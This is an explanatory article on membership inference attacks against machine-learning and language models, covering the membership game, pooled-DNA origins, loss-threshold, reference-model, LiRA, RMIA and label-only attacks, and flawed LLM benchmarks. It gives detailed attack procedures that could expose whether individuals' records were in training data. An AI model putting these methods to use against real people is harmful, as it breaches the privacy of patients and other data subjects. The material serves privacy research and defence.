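# Membership inference attacks on machine-learning models, and whether security baselines should defer their mitigation

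## What does a membership inference attack find out?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The record might be a patient's chart, a photograph, a row in a bank's customer table or a paragraph of text. The attacker already has the record, or most of it, and wants only that yes-or-no answer. Researchers call a record in the training data a member and any other record a non-member. They call the model under attack the target model.

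Models leak this fact because of the way developers train them. Each training example for a classifier pairs an input with the right answer, say a scan with a diagnosis. Given an input, the classifier outputs a probability for every possible answer, and the probability on an answer is the model's confidence in it. The loss is a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the right answer, so confidences of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1 give losses of about 0.01, 0.69 and 2.3. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to lower the loss on batches of training examples. Because the model is trained only on members, they tend to end up with lower loss than non-members. Some of that gap is memorisation, meaning the model's dependence on one training record beyond what the rest of the data would teach it.

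The simplest attack guesses that an example was a member of the training set whenever the model's loss on it is low. It makes many mistakes, since an easy non-member can have a lower loss than a difficult member.

### The membership game

Researchers borrowed a device from cryptography to say exactly what the attacker is trying to do. They describe a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. The version in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) goes like this:

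1. The challenger draws a training set of *n* records at random from some population.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on tails, the challenger draws a fresh one from the population.
3. The challenger trains the target model on the training set.
4. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and also knows the population and the size of the training set.
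5. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

Details of the game can change the result. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) draw the record only from outside the training set when the coin lands tails. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts the field's many games into one notation, gives a case where this goes wrong. Suppose one value makes up half the population. Any training set of reasonable size will contain it, so it will almost never appear as a non-member. An attacker who answers "member" on seeing that value, and "non-member" otherwise, has an advantage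 of nearly one half without using the model.

Who picks the record probably matters more. The game measures the risk to an average person if the challenger picks at random, and the worst case if the attacker picks, because the attacker will choose an outlier that the model would get wrong unless it had trained on that record. The average risk can be low even when a few unusual people face a high risk. In another version of the game, the attacker tries to infer whether a person's data was used, rather than a particular record, since one person may have contributed many records. Salem and colleagues link that version to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and they note that it gives the attacker an easier task.

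### When membership is itself the secret

Learning that a record was in a training set reveals that it met the criteria for inclusion. The MIT lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security* use the example of a model trained only on data from patients with HIV. Anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in that data learns that the neighbour has HIV. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a study of patients with a rare disease in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

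If a general hospital trains on all its patients, membership shows only that the neighbour was once a patient there. A crawl of the public web is further still down the scale. Membership then shows that a crawler fetched a page which anyone could have fetched, and usually this tells the attacker nothing about the page's author that the page doesn't. (The author may still want to know whether a company trained on the page, and the same test serves that purpose.)

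How much the attacker learns also depends on what they already know. Someone who has the neighbour's full chart, including the diagnosis, gains very little from confirming membership. The attack is useful when the attacker's copy of the record lacks the fact that membership would disclose.

### Pooled DNA, 2008

Membership inference attacks began in genetics, with a forensic problem, before they were applied to machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to tell whether a given person's DNA was present in a sample containing DNA from many people. They worked with SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. A person carries two copies of each, so the share of the "A" variant in one person is 0, 0.5 or 1, but in a pool of people it can be anything from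 0 to 1.

At each SNP, the method measures how far the person's value is from the share in a reference population, then subtracts how far it is from the share in the pool. Suppose the reference share is 0.30 and the person has two A copies, a value of 1. If this person is one of 1,000 contributors and the other 999 match the reference exactly, the pool's share is 0.3007 and the difference is 0.0007. That is too small to be useful at a single SNP, because chance variation among the other 999 people is far larger. But over hundreds of thousands of SNPs, a contributor's differences are positive on average while an outsider's cancel out, and a standard statistical test can detect this.

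In laboratory pools of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues' test identified every contributor and flagged no outsiders. In two-person mixtures it also flagged the contributors' relatives, so a parent's genotype can be enough to detect a child's DNA. Their simulations suggested that 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs would be enough to detect someone who supplied as little as 0.1% of the DNA.

Genetic studies of disease had been publishing this kind of pooled frequency, partly to keep individual genotypes hidden. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by closing public access to the pooled figures from studies they had funded. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) collects five views on the decision, which differ considerably. George Church thought restrictions would shut out the researchers most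 likely to find something new, and preferred to stop promising participants anonymity. Martin Bobrow wanted to keep the restrictions for the time being and outlaw deliberate re-identification. He also observed that the method can do only limited harm unless the attacker already has a named person's genome data from another source.

In 2018 NIH reopened access to the summary results of most of its studies. Green (2018) reported in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, a post co-written with NIH's policy office, that the agency knew of no one who had been matched to a study this way outside research designed to show that it could happen. This evidence is limited because a person who quietly matches a neighbour to a study has no reason to report it. Still, similar results kept appearing in journals and public databases while NIH restricted access, so would-be attackers had material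 to work with. NIH kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits.

NIH is stricter about sharing trained models than about sharing genomic summary results. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) treats the parameters of a generative model as derivatives of the controlled-access genomic data used to train it. Researchers with approval may still build such models, but they may share them only with approved collaborators and may not keep them after the project closes. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described this as a temporary pause and asked for ways to reduce leakage, giving membership inference as its example of how data can leak. Boja's National Cancer Institute slides, *Data Sharing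 in Digital Age* (2026), still presented the rule in March 2026. A draft policy from December 2025 (NIH, 2025) gave genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls.

### Three neighbouring attacks

Newspapers and some research papers confuse membership inference with other attacks on training data, such as data extraction, which recovers the records themselves. MIT gives the example of an attacker who might extract working passwords and keys from a code-writing model trained on private repositories. Extraction often uses membership inference. The attacker samples a large amount of text from the model, then uses a membership test to pick out the passages that probably came from the training data.

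In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record, perhaps everything about a patient except one test result, and uses the model to fill in the missing part.

The term "model inversion" is used less consistently. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attacks that rebuild a typical example of a class, such as an image that resembles the training images for that class without being any one of them. In Salem and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker infers a hidden attribute, as in attribute inference, but the target can be anyone in the population, including people outside the training set. A successful inversion can therefore disclose something about a person whose data the developer never had. Whether that is a privacy failure of the model is open to dispute, because a model that has learned a true pattern will support guesses about everyone who fits it. Membership inference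 avoids this difficulty because it concerns only whether a particular record was in the training set.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With the least access, the attacker sees only the model's chosen label, as with some spam filters. Many online services also return a confidence score for each label, which shows the attacker much more precisely how well the model fits the record. Both are black-box access, in which the attacker sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access means having the full weights. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this, and the owner of a phone with a model stored on it may too. Grey-box access falls in between, where the attacker knows, for instance, the model's architecture or which public model the developer started from.

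An attacker who steals a model through its query interface moves from black-box to white-box access. An operator can cap the number of queries. Besides access, most attacks need data that resembles the training data. The attacker uses this data to train reference models (many papers say "shadow models") and so learn how members and non-members typically score.

### Counting hits and mistakes

Take an invented test on 2,000 records, half of them members:

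| | Attacker says "member" | Attacker says "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members, here 1%. The prior is the probability, before any attack, that a record is a member, here 50%. Precision is the share of records called members that are members, here 100 out of 110, or 91%. TPR and FPR do not depend on the prior, but precision falls as members become rarer.

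Most attacks give each record a score and call it a member when the score passes some threshold. A lower threshold correctly identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold produces a curve. The area under it, or AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, and equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

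Carlini and colleagues argue that AUC and plain accuracy are the wrong measures of privacy. They compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first can expose a person.

Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and ran the low-loss attack on it. The attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. Yet only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, were members. When they allowed only one false positive per 1,000 non-members, the attack found no members at all. Its 60% accuracy came largely from identifying non-members by their high losses. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a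 very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This measure is more informative for anyone worried about individuals, though it is of little use for assessing an attacker who will act on uncertain guesses.

### Baselines, levels and deferral

The writers of security baselines have to decide whether organisations should be required to defend against these attacks. A baseline is a published minimum set of security controls that systems of a given kind are expected to meet. A control is a single requirement or safeguard, such as a cap on the number of queries per user. Some baselines sort their controls into verification levels, which state how much assurance a system needs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, has three levels in version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools, and Level 2 is for systems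 that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for high-assurance settings such as critical infrastructure, according to a summary by the assurance company LRQA.

Deferring a control means leaving a known safeguard out of the current version of a baseline, or including it without making it binding yet, with the intention of requiring it in a later version. Placing a control at Level 2 or 3 is not deferral, because the control then applies to some systems immediately. Permanently dropping a control because the drafters think it isn't worth the cost is not deferral either. Deferred and rejected controls can both be absent from a baseline, so readers can't tell them apart unless the drafters say which is which.

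## How do the attacks work?

Membership inference attacks compare how well the target model fits a record with how well it would fit that record if the record had not been in the training data. The attacker can't observe the second quantity, and the attacks differ mainly in how they estimate it. The crudest attacks use the same estimate for every record, while in the strongest the attacker trains many models to estimate it separately for each record.

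### Why a model fits members better

A model is usually more accurate on its own training data than on new data from the same population. This difference is called the generalisation gap, and a model with a large gap is overfitted. A very simple attack labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, and a non-member otherwise. Suppose a model classifies all of its training records and 80% of new ones correctly. The attack then labels every member correctly but mislabels 80% of non-members, so it is right 60% of the time on an even mix of the two. On such a mix, its accuracy is always one half plus half the gap, and its advantage in the membership game equals the gap.

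*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* proves a more general version. If the loss has a maximum, an attacker can answer "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss. The attacker's advantage is then the average loss on new records minus the average loss on members, divided by that maximum, so an overfitted model always leaks some information about membership.

A model can also leak membership without overfitting, as the same paper shows with a deliberately dishonest training program. For each real training record, the program uses a secret key to compute an extra record with a made-up label, and trains on both. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and generalises well. But anyone with the key can compute the extra record for a particular person and check whether the model returns the made-up label, which indicates that the person's record was in the training data. This requires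 collusion between the program's author and the attacker, so it isn't evidence about honestly trained models.

Carlini and colleagues trained many image classifiers in 2021 and found that one was 100 times more vulnerable than another with the same gap between training and test accuracy. The more accurate models also tended to be easier to attack.

The gap is an average, but memorisation is concentrated in a minority of records. Most training records resemble many others, so the model would fit them well without training on them. The model can fit an unusual record, such as a mislabelled photograph or a patient with an odd combination of symptoms, only by adjusting to it specifically. A model can therefore have a small gap and still depend heavily on a few such records.

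### The loss threshold

An attacker using the low-loss attack has to choose a threshold for what counts as low. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) used the model's average training loss, which developers often publish, so the attack needed one query and did not require the attacker to train a model.

The paper tested this on three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, CIFAR-100 has the same format with 100 categories, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits. On equal numbers of members and non-members, precision was 87% on CIFAR-100, 69% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on MNIST. The attack caught more than 99% of the members in each collection. These figures imply that on CIFAR-10 it also mislabelled about 44% of the non-members as members.

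The attack makes these mistakes because it applies one threshold to easy and difficult records alike.

### Reference models and an attack classifier

An older and more expensive method learns what membership looks like from examples. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced it as the first membership inference attack on machine-learning classifiers available only through queries. The attacker:

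1. collects data that resembles the target model's training data;
2. trains a number of reference models on random samples of it, using the same algorithm or the same commercial service that produced the target model;
3. sends each reference model its own training records and an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out";
4. trains a classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs, with a separate classifier for each category the target model can predict;
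5. sends the record in question to the target model and passes the output to the classifier.

An attacker without suitable data can sometimes generate it by querying the target model. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its features, keeps the changes that raise the model's confidence in a chosen category, and repeats until the confidence is high. On shopping data, this took 156 queries per synthetic record. Using synthetic instead of real data lowered the attack's precision only from 94% to 90%, but the attack identified about half of the members instead of nearly all. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail for inputs as complex as high-resolution photographs.

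"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" reports attacks on models that Google and Amazon trained on data customers uploaded. The attacks didn't rely on knowing what kind of model either company used. One model sorted shoppers into 100 styles based on which of 600 products they had bought. With 20 reference models, the attack on Google's version reached 94% precision when half the tested records came from the training data. For a model that predicted a patient's main procedure from Texas hospital records, precision was 66% overall but above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures. On a census model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, the attack did no better than guessing.

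That census model had almost no generalisation gap and only two possible answers. More possible answers give the attacker more to see, and the model has to learn finer distinctions to separate them. When Shokri and colleagues sorted the same shoppers into 2, 10, 50 and 100 styles, the attack's precision rose from 51% to 55%, 86% and 94%. The gap grew as well, so the two causes are hard to separate. The type of model also made a difference, as Google's shopping model leaked more than two Amazon models with larger gaps.

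Many of these early target models were poor. The CIFAR-100 model classified only 20% of new pictures correctly, while the one that Carlini and colleagues attacked five years later classified 60% correctly. High attack accuracy against such a poor model is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a well-trained one.

### Why average accuracy misled

Most early papers reported an attack's accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, or its AUC. Carlini and colleagues re-ran the earlier attacks on the same models and compared accuracy with the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows three of the earlier attacks and their own, LiRA.

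| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Reference models and classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The third attack picks the 10% of records that least resemble their neighbours and makes confident guesses only about those. On CIFAR-10 it was the least accurate of the earlier attacks, yet it identified more members at the low false-positive rate than any other that could be measured there.

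Accuracy is misleading here because it weights missed members and false alarms equally. An attacker who wants to expose patients or extract training text can miss most members but needs to be right about the ones they identify. An attack that mislabels 44% of non-members is useless for either purpose. AUC has a similar fault, since more than half of it comes from false-positive rates above 50%.

This changed how researchers evaluate attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026), an attack paper, calls the focus on low false-positive rates a convention and gives AUC only for comparison with older work. It also reports the area under only the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve, which it argues is more stable than a measurement at a single point.

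Carlini and colleagues also report results at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With 25,000 non-members and ten repetitions of the attack, that rate allows two or three false positives in total, so these results are much less certain than those at 0.1%.

### LiRA: a separate test for each record

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, estimates how the model would score a particular record with and without training on it. The attacker:

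1. trains many reference models on random samples, so that half of them include the record and half don't;
2. takes each model's confidence *p* in the right answer for the record and converts it to a score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*));
3. fits one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores from models trained on the record, and another to the scores from the rest;
4. computes the target model's score for the record and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second;
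5. calls the record a member if this ratio is above a threshold.

In symbols, for a target model with score *s*, the ratio is

Λ = N(*s*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of a normal curve with the given mean and variance. The conversion in step 2 is needed because confidences pile up near 0 and 1 and don't follow a bell curve. It also spreads out high values, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

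In an invented example, the target model's confidence in the right answer is 0.99, which gives a score of 4.6. Scores from models trained on the record average 4, scores from other models average 2, and both sets have a standard deviation of 1. The target's score is 0.6 above the first mean and 2.6 above the second, so it is exp((2.6² − 0.6²)/2), or about 24, times likelier to come from a model trained on the record than from one that wasn't. If the record had an even chance of being a member beforehand, the odds that it is a member are now about 24 to 1.

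Now suppose the target model is equally confident about an easier record, for which the averages are 5 and 4.6. The ratio is 0.92, which is very slight evidence against membership. The loss threshold would classify both records the same way.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that thresholding the likelihood ratio catches the most members possible at any given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal test, because it uses a single score instead of the whole model and assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

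The bell curves are still useful because an attacker with 128 models that didn't train on a record can't directly observe what happens one time in 1,000, but can estimate it from a fitted curve. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, fitting the curves raised the true-positive rate from 1.9% to 5.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They raised it to 8.4% by also querying mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture, since developers usually train on such copies too.

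The CIFAR results in the table come from 256 reference models and target models that trained on 25,000 pictures. At the 8.4% rate, the attack correctly identifies about 2,100 members and wrongly flags about 25 of 25,000 non-members. Each reference model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. The attack used the same reference models for every picture, and going beyond 64 brought diminishing gains.

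The main experiments gave the attacker some generous advantages. The reference models drew on the same pool of pictures as the target model, and the attacker knew how the developer had trained it. Carlini and colleagues relaxed these assumptions one at a time:

- Using reference data with no overlap with the target's training set made no difference.
- Using a different network design cost a little. Against one publicly available model, the true-positive rate fell from 5% to 4%.
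- Using pictures from a different source reduced the true-positive rate.

For each new record, an attacker must normally train new models that include it. Carlini and colleagues therefore also tested an offline version of the attack, which trains all its reference models in advance, without the record. It estimates how often a non-member would score as high as the record does, which is about one time in 200 in the first invented example. They found that the offline version lowered the true-positive rate by at most a fifth at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, though later researchers had much less success with it.

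### RMIA: fewer reference models

Training hundreds of models is cheap for small pictures and very expensive for anything large. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA that works with very few. It supplements the reference models with a comparison against ordinary records from the population. The attacker:

1. divides the target model's confidence on the record by the average confidence of the reference models on it;
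2. does the same for many random records from the population;
3. counts the share of random records whose ratio the record in question matches or beats, by a chosen margin;
4. calls the record a member if that share is high enough.

Suppose, again as an invented example, that the target model's confidence in a record is 0.90 and the reference models average 0.60, a ratio of 1.5. The high ratio could mean that the record was in the training data, or perhaps that the target model is just better trained and more confident about everything. If 970 of 1,000 random records have a lower ratio, the second explanation becomes unlikely. With no extra margin in the comparison, an attack that labels a record a member when its ratio is higher than those of at least 97% of random records should have a false-positive rate of about 3%.

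In the offline version, none of the reference models was trained on the record, so the attack scales up their average confidence to approximate the average across a mix of models trained with and without it.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR models at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ten times stricter than in the earlier table:

| Reference models | CIFAR-10: LiRA | CIFAR-10: RMIA | CIFAR-100: LiRA | CIFAR-100: RMIA |
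|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, offline | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 4, offline | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 127, offline | 1.4% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 11.5% |
| 254, half trained on the record | 3.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 11.4% |

RMIA's lead is large when the attacker has few models or can't train on the record. With 254 models it nearly disappears, and on CIFAR-100 the remaining difference is well within the variation between target models. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, RMIA with four models found 0.45% of members at this false-positive rate, while offline LiRA found 0.01%. So an attacker with few models can identify far more members than LiRA's results suggest, but still only a small fraction of a large training set.

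The offline LiRA figures are disputed. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the code released by Carlini and colleagues and got much weaker results than the original paper reported, as two other groups had. In Zarifzadeh's tests, the offline version found less than half as many CIFAR-10 members as the full attack. If the original figures are right, RMIA's advantage over offline LiRA is smaller than in these tests.

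RMIA also works better on records unlike the training data. When the non-members came from a different image dataset than the training data, offline LiRA did little better than guessing. This matters for extracting training data, where most candidates are unlike anything in the training set.

### When the model returns only a label

All of these attacks work best when the attacker can see the model's confidence, which many products don't show. With only the predicted label, the obvious attack is to guess that every correctly classified record was in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a better attack, which measures how much an input can be altered before the label changes.

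In the simplest classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight boundary, an input's distance from the boundary determines the model's confidence exactly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assumed that something similar holds for neural networks. Their strongest single attack starts from an input that the model labels differently from the record, moves it step by step towards the record while keeping it on the other side of the boundary, and measures the remaining distance. If that distance is large, the attack classifies the record as a member. A version that takes less computation adds random noise to the record and counts how often the label stays the same.

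On a CIFAR-100 model trained on 30,000 images, the attack based only on whether the model's label was correct was right 83.5% of the time, the distance attack 88.0%, and an attack using full confidence scores 88.1%. On CIFAR-10, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record, at an estimated cost of about 25 cents, to match the confidence-score attack. Hiding or blurring the confidence scores is therefore a weak defence.

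These were average accuracies, and in 2021 Carlini and colleagues asked whether label-only attacks would also work at low false-positive rates. The early ones mostly didn't. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) found in *OSLO* that none identified more than 0.3% of members on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their own attack identified 6.7%, with one query per record.

OSLO uses two groups of reference models to decide how much to alter each picture. The first group, none of which trained on the picture, supplies the direction of a small change that should cause a wrong label. The attack increases the change until the second group's confidence in the right label is low, then sends the altered picture to the target model. If the target model still gives the right label, its prediction is unusually resistant to change, and the attack classifies the picture as part of the training data.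 Larger changes produce fewer false alarms.

Peng and colleagues compared the attacks when each labels about 4% of CIFAR-10 pictures as members. The older distance attack was wrong about 39% of the pictures it labeled as members, and OSLO was wrong about 10%. The older attack applies one distance threshold to every picture, a weakness it shares with the loss threshold. OSLO needs fewer queries, but it has to train its own models on data like the target's. Researchers have since applied label-only attacks to pre-trained language models, as in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025).

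### Which records are exposed

A true-positive rate of 8.4% is an average across members, whose chances of exposure vary. Some records are easy to identify in almost any model trained on them, and others hardly ever are.

Carlini and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 unusual pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. For each picture, they compared the scores from models trained with and without it, dividing the difference between the two means by the sum of the two standard deviations. The result would be 1 for the first invented example above. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures clustered tightly around 0. Correctly labelled pictures from another collection had somewhat higher values, CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels had higher values still, and CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels had the highest.

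Choquette-Choo and colleagues found much the same with label-only attacks, which always became more precise when they targeted only outliers, except against models with strong protections. Similarly, Shokri and colleagues found in 2016 that precision was generally higher for categories that made up less of the training data. In a medical dataset, the outliers may well be people with the rare conditions or unusual histories that they would most want to keep private.

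Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that the same change in training can make a model more accurate and expose its members more. They trained models on 2,500 pictures, with and without shifted copies of each. The copies raised accuracy on new pictures from 50% to 59%, narrowed the generalisation gap and weakened attacks on the original pictures. But they strengthened an attack that queried the shifted copies, because the model had fitted those too. Carlini and colleagues later found that richer sets of altered copies made models harder to attack overall, even when the attacker used the same alterations. The two studies used different training recipes and measures, so the effect of adding altered copies, a common technique, probably depends on how the developer does it.

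### Estimating vulnerability without reference models

A developer could run LiRA against a model to measure its exposure, but would have to train dozens or hundreds more models for each version. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, found a way to estimate LiRA's success from the target model's losses alone.

Most vulnerable members are records on which the model would have had a high loss without training on them, but now has a low loss. They look like easy non-members, so a loss threshold can't pick them out. But an attacker can detect that they are missing from the high-loss end, because new records from the same population still include the usual share of difficult cases with high losses, while the members include almost none.

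The loss attack is good only at recognising non-members, but a developer can use it to estimate how well LiRA, a much stronger attack, would recognise members. The developer finds the loss that only one member in 1,000 exceeds, then measures the share of non-members that exceed it. Multiplying this share by a constant gives an estimate of LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

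Dodd and colleagues fitted the constant on image classifiers covering ten designs and four datasets, and took the true values from LiRA attacks with 64 reference models each. The root-mean-square error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for estimates from the generalisation gap and 4.6 for estimates from RMIA with two reference models. When they fitted the constant on three datasets and predicted the fourth, the error rose to 6.4 points.

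An error of that size is tolerable when a model's true-positive rate is 30%, but it is too large to tell whether a rate is 0.5% or 2%. The method is better at ranking models, and within each dataset it put them in nearly the same order as LiRA did. It is therefore more suitable for a developer choosing between training set-ups than for one who has to show that a finished model is safe.

The method has other limits. The high-loss end is informative only if training changes the model's behaviour on individual records, which often doesn't happen in text collections with many near-duplicates. For small language models, Dodd and colleagues had to use the loss attack's AUC instead. The method also needs the training data, so it is a tool for developers, not attackers. It gives a single figure for the whole model, so a developer can't use it to identify which people are at risk. Other researchers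 have developed scores for individual records that also avoid reference models, and a developer worried about outliers would need those as well.

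## Do the attacks work on large language models?

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the start of a passage, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss on the passage is the average penalty over the tokens that actually came next. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous general collection of text, much of it from the public web. Many then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised collection. Membership inference does poorly on single texts from pre-training and considerably better on fine-tuning data. For a while, the most popular benchmarks obscured this difference by making weak attacks look strong.

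### Why language models are harder targets

Pre-training collections are so large that a single text has little effect on the model. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024). Developers also tend to train for only about one pass, or epoch, through the collection. Earlier studies that reported successful attacks on language models mostly looked at models trained for more than ten epochs.

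Documents also share text, because websites copy news stories, programmers paste the same functions, and writers quote the same speeches. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured this overlap on the Pile, a public training collection with a random test portion that its curators had set aside. For each test document, the study counted the share of seven-word runs that also appear in the training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for code from GitHub. A document can therefore be labeled a non-member even though the model has trained on most of its seven-word runs.

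Then there is cost. LiRA needs dozens or hundreds of reference models, and hardly anyone can afford to pre-train even one large language model for the purpose. Attackers have looked for cheaper ways to estimate how a model would treat a text it had never seen:

- subtract the loss of some other published language model on the same text (the reference-based attack);
- divide the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program, since repetitive text is easy for any model;
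- compare the loss with the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text;
- look only at the tokens the model found least likely, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few that surprise it badly.

### Single texts from pre-training

Duan and colleagues ran these four attacks and the plain loss threshold against Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). Members came from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, so the two groups had the same sources and dates.

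No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model, except on GitHub code, where AUCs went as high as 0.72. The loss threshold scored 0.513 and the reference-based attack 0.558 against the 12-billion-parameter model on texts from the whole Pile. Larger models were slightly easier to attack, and removing duplicates from the training data made the attacks weaker.

Duan and colleagues then looked for the causes. On a separate set of models trained for different numbers of passes over their data, the attacks improved steadily with each extra pass. Overlap between non-members and the training data also mattered. When the researchers kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data, the best AUC on biomedical papers rose from about 0.56 to 0.79. This filter keeps the most unusual non-members, which are easy to tell from ordinary text, so the result helps explain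 the attacks' performance but does not improve them.

They also edited members to test whether the attacks still recognised them. When they replaced a single token with a random one, the loss threshold never classified the text as a member, even at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of real non-members. An attacker whose copy had one typing error would wrongly conclude that the text was not in the training data. Someone worried about leaks would count the edited copy as exposed, since nearly everything in it is in the training data.

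These results left open whether the low-compute attacks were too weak or whether there was little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, answered much of this question by running LiRA, which needs far more compute. They pre-trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on C4, a public collection of web text. For each experiment they took a fixed pool of up to 100 million texts and trained every model on a random half. They used 128 reference models per attack, and doubling that to 256 barely changed the AUC.

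In the main experiment, each model made one pass over 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently.

| Model size (millions of parameters) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack worked, but only weakly. It beat guessing at every model size, but its score never reached 0.7. The researchers had expected roughly the same score at each size and have no firm explanation for the ups and downs. When they kept the training set fixed at about 8.3 million texts and varied only the model size, larger models were consistently more vulnerable to the attack.

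Extra training passes raised the attack's AUC here too. The AUC was 0.744 on a 44-million-parameter model trained for two passes over half the data, against 0.620 on one trained for a single pass over all of it. Over ten passes, the AUC on a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But the gain was mostly in the middle of the ROC curve, and at very low false-positive rates the later passes sometimes made the attack less effective.

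Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 287 were not in it. Whether the attack identified a given training text often depended on the order in which the model saw the texts. Longer texts and those seen late in training were easier to identify.

Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what attacks using less compute can achieve. For models of this kind that seems right, since no outsider will have 128 models trained the same way as the target. But they tested models of only up to about a billion parameters, and commercial models are far larger. Duan and colleagues' results at 12 billion parameters are consistent with the limit, but they come from the weaker attacks.

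### Benchmarks that give the answer away

These studies found almost nothing, but others from the same period reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9 on pre-trained models. Most of the difference comes from how researchers chose the non-members.

Outsiders don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers had to guess. They usually treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members of the training set and later texts as non-members. In WikiMIA, the most popular of these benchmarks, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. An attack can do well on such a benchmark by detecting that a page is about 2023.

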